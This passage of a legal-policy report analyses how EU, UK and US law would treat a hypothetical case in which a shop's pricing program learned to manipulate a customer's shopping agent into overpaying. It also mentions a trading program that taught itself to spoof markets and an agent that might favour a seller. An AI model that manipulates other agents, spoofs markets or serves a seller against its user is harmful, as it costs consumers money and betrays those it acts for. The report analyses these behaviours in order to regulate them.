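On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the details. Three of the proposed rules come close to Nora's case:

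- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, but Nora's loss came from the timing of prices rather than from how the shop presented them.
- Article 13 would restrict personalised prices based on profiling, but only where they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out.
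- Article 5(3) would widen the definition of vulnerability to include any circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Delegating a weekly purchase probably isn't such a circumstance.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds that the proposal has rules on AI agents that act for people. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use agents or face personalised prices.

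Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects more generally that the proposal still leaves users to do much of the work of protecting themselves, even though companies observe how people behave, infer their weaknesses and adapt. Shaping is a good example of that adaptation.

The Act couldn't help Nora yet in any case, because it is still a proposal. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that it now goes to the European Parliament and the Council. If they adopt it, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border violations.

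In March 2026, the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published a paper on agentic AI that gives clearer guidance on who is responsible for what an agent does. As the law firm Cripps summarises the CMA's position, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for a human employee, even if another company supplied the software. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. So in the UK, the shop couldn't blame its program or its developer, but the CMA would still have to show that the shop's pricing was unfair to consumers.

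### Unfairness and market manipulation in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. The ban on deception fits this case poorly, because the FTC would have to show that the shop was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and the shop did not promise that its prices would stay low.

Unfairness is more promising, since it requires neither a false statement nor intent. The FTC would have to prove three things, and the shop would have an answer to each:

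1. *The practice causes substantial injury, or is likely to.* The FTC can count a small harm to many people, so it could rely on the $1.55 million. The shop would point to the bargains it gave at the start, but the $155 per customer already allows for those.
2. *Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.* The shop would say that Nora could have told her agent to compare prices every week. The FTC could reply that she had no reason to, and that the shop's own discounts had taught the agent to stop.
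3. *Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.* The shop would argue that automated pricing keeps its costs down and that customers like discounts. It would find it harder to explain how anyone benefits from a price that falls only when an agent is about to look elsewhere.

The FTC would have a reasonable case, but Nora still might not get her money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of getting refunds directly through the courts. To get refunds in a case like this, the FTC would now usually have to win an order against the shop and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is difficult when nobody at the shop knew about it. Nora couldn't sue under the federal Act herself, though some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits over unfair practices.

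The FTC can also act against unfair methods of competition, a separate power that it is using against Project Nessie. That power might work better against a scheme that raises prices across a market than against one that overcharges the users of a particular agent.

Market-manipulation laws would matter if the agents traded futures or shares, but they don't cover retail purchases. The US law against spoofing requires prosecutors to prove intent, which would be hard with a program like Byrd's that learned to spoof on its own. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation partly by its effects, including misleading signals about supply or demand, so it is better suited to programs that discover such tactics themselves.

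### Laws on pricing programs

Several US states have passed laws specifically on pricing programs, but most attention has gone to collusion. The table shows how three laws passed in 2025 would apply to exploitative agents.

| Law | What it restricts | Collusion only? | Effect on Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's amendment to its antitrust law | Using a shared pricing program as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Yes, apart from coercion | None, because the shop acted alone |
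| New York's law on rents | Landlords' use of programs that coordinate rents | Yes | None |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Personalised prices shown without a notice that an algorithm used the customer's data | No | The shop might have to post a notice, but could still charge $25 |

The federal case against RealPage, whose software helped landlords set rents, was also about collusion. Manchon (2026) explains in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that the Justice Department treated RealPage as a party to the landlords' coordination. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the company from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. Such a rule wouldn't have affected Nora's shop, which used only its own records.

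New York's disclosure law comes closest to covering this case, because the shop's program used a record of Nora's orders to set its prices. A missing notice would also be far easier to prove than manipulation. But the notice would appear next to the price, where Nora's agent would see it and she wouldn't. It would protect her only if it prompted the agent to compare prices again.

### Whether Nora has to pay

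Cancelling the contract, if Nora could, would be simpler than a lawsuit over unfair pricing. But the law is generally moving towards holding people to the deals their software makes.

The clearest statement of this approach is a model law on automated contracting from the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025). The commission adopted it in 2024 as a template for national laws, so it has force only in countries that enact it. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a program's actions to the person who uses the program to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this, so Nora's orders are attributed to her. Article 10 is less helpful to the shop, since a business that breaks a rule can't escape the consequences just because it used an automated system.

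The model law also has an optional exception for surprises. Under Article 8, the shop couldn't rely on an order if two things were true:

- Nora could not reasonably have expected her agent to place it.
- The shop knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect it.

Nora would struggle to meet the first condition, because she expected her agent to buy cat food every week and $25 is not an absurd price for a $20 sack. On the second condition, she could argue that the shop should have noticed what its program was doing. Nobody there knew, but the sales records would show a price that fell to $18 whenever a comparison was due. However, Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so the shop could try to exclude it in its terms of sale.

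A court in Singapore faced a similar question about knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller sued. The court found for the seller because the programmer who wrote the program hadn't known that buyers would be acting by mistake. That program followed fixed rules. A programmer is even less likely to have known about a tactic that a program learns by itself, so a test based on the programmer's knowledge would favour Nora's shop.

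Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law that lets two programs form a contract even if no human knows about it. A recent federal appeals ruling also treats an agent's actions as its user's, though in a different area of law. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users. Manchon reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking Comet, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The case continues. The ruling helps people who want to use independent shopping agents, but the same reasoning would make it harder for them to deny responsibility for what the agents buy.

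EU law offers Nora two ways to get out of her purchases, neither of which depends on her having been exploited. First, online buyers can usually withdraw from a purchase within 14 days, which might let her return the last two sacks. Second, a consumer isn't bound by an order unless the shop ensures that they explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, normally by clicking a button. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give that acknowledgement. If it can't, Nora might be able to get out of every order, including the bargains, and no shop could safely sell to an agent. Lawmakers are therefore likely to close this loophole, which would remove one of Nora's few defences.

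### Extending the law to manipulated agents

Lawmakers could fill the gap most directly by treating manipulating an agent like manipulating its owner. Busch recommends that unfair-practices rules cover both. Nora would no longer have to show that the program had influenced her personally, but a court would still have to decide whether it had manipulated her agent or just bargained hard.

Suppose another shop offers every new customer 12 weeks at $18 and then charges everyone $25. A customer who forgets to compare prices loses at least as much as Nora did, but most people would call this an introductory offer. To tell the two shops apart, an investigator could send each one two agents that are identical except that one compares prices every week. Nora's shop would charge more to the agent that had stopped comparing prices, while the other shop would charge both agents the same.

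Even that difference doesn't prove exploitation. Shops have long charged less to customers who bother to find a coupon, and few people think that should be illegal. Nora's shop is different because its early discounts caused the inattention it later profited from. To prove this, the investigator would need to rerun the shop's program against an agent whose checking habits never change and see whether the early discounts disappear. An outsider could rarely do that without the shop's cooperation or a court order.

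### Duties of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the buyer's own agent. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a US bill, S. 5051, that would do this. It would also require large platforms to let in registered agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the bill one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate AI agents that deal with consumers.

*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's reasonable expectations. The agent would have to show the care and skill of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position and keep real-time records that the user can request. Users couldn't waive these duties. The FTC would enforce them, and in setting fines it would count each affected user as a separate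 violation.

Loyalty rules make the most sense when an agent's provider has a conflict of interest. If Nora's agent belonged to the shop or took payments from it, it might have favored the shop by no longer comparing prices. Busch suggests a similar duty of "loyalty by design" and disclosure of commercial relationships that might affect an agent's choices.

In the fictional case, however, the agent was loyal but gullible, so Nora would have to rely on the duty of care. A prudent person who had found the same shop cheapest for 12 weeks might well stop checking too. But this human standard may be too low for software that can compare prices in seconds, and a court might instead ask what a competent software agent would have done.

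The draft also puts the burden on the wrong party from Nora's point of view, because her agent's provider could face a penalty while the shop kept its profit. The prospect of penalties would push providers to build agents that are harder to exploit, which would help future customers. But an agent with a strict duty only to its own user might also have more reason to exploit weaker agents, so a loyalty rule would need to limit what an agent may do to others.

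### Strict liability for the deployer

Under strict liability, the shop would have to compensate Nora for the harm its program caused, even if no one was at fault. The shop chose the program, received the profit and is the only party that can change the program's goal. Strict liability would also address what Manchon and a co-author call "functional innocence", in which everyone in a chain of decisions can defend their own part and no one is held responsible. Some US lawmakers want to make lawsuits over AI easier, although Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft aimed at developers rather than businesses that use their products.

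Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but courts must still define harm. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the injury is obvious. In a negotiation, a higher price always costs the buyer money, and a rule that made sellers refund every such loss would abolish bargaining. Courts would therefore have to distinguish exploitation from a good deal for the seller. If they drew the line badly, shops might stop offering introductory discounts to avoid lawsuits.

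Strict liability could also make buyers careless. If Nora could always recover the difference, she would have no reason to pay for a better agent, and the provider of her current one would have little reason to improve it. A court could reduce her compensation if she had ignored an obvious warning or chosen an agent with a known flaw. But that would bring back some of the arguments about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

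### Competition among buyers' agents

Lawmakers could also leave the problem to the market. If Nora's agent costs her $155 a year, a rival provider could advertise one that doesn't. New rules might be outdated by the time they took effect. According to Nair's *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act*, the FTC considers existing law sufficient. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that Warner's bill aims to give consumers more choice among agents.

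Sellers may also find it profitable to deal fairly with agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells AI tools for negotiating with car dealers. Shefska argues that dealers who give agents prompt and accurate quotes will win customers from those who refuse. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a dealer that welcomes agents could also save its salespeople hours. Such quotes wouldn't have protected Nora, though, because her shop provided them too.

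Competition works only if customers can switch agents and have a reason to. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) warns that large platforms could restrict rival agents or steer users towards their own products. Busch is especially concerned about agents built into phone or computer operating systems, which could become the main or even the only way many people shop. He therefore thinks regulating too late is now a greater risk than regulating too early.

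Nora might not switch agents even if she were free to choose, because hers delivered the right cat food every week and could truthfully report that the shop had been cheapest every time it checked. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their losses either. Independent testers could help by running popular agents against sellers' programs over many orders and publishing what each agent paid.
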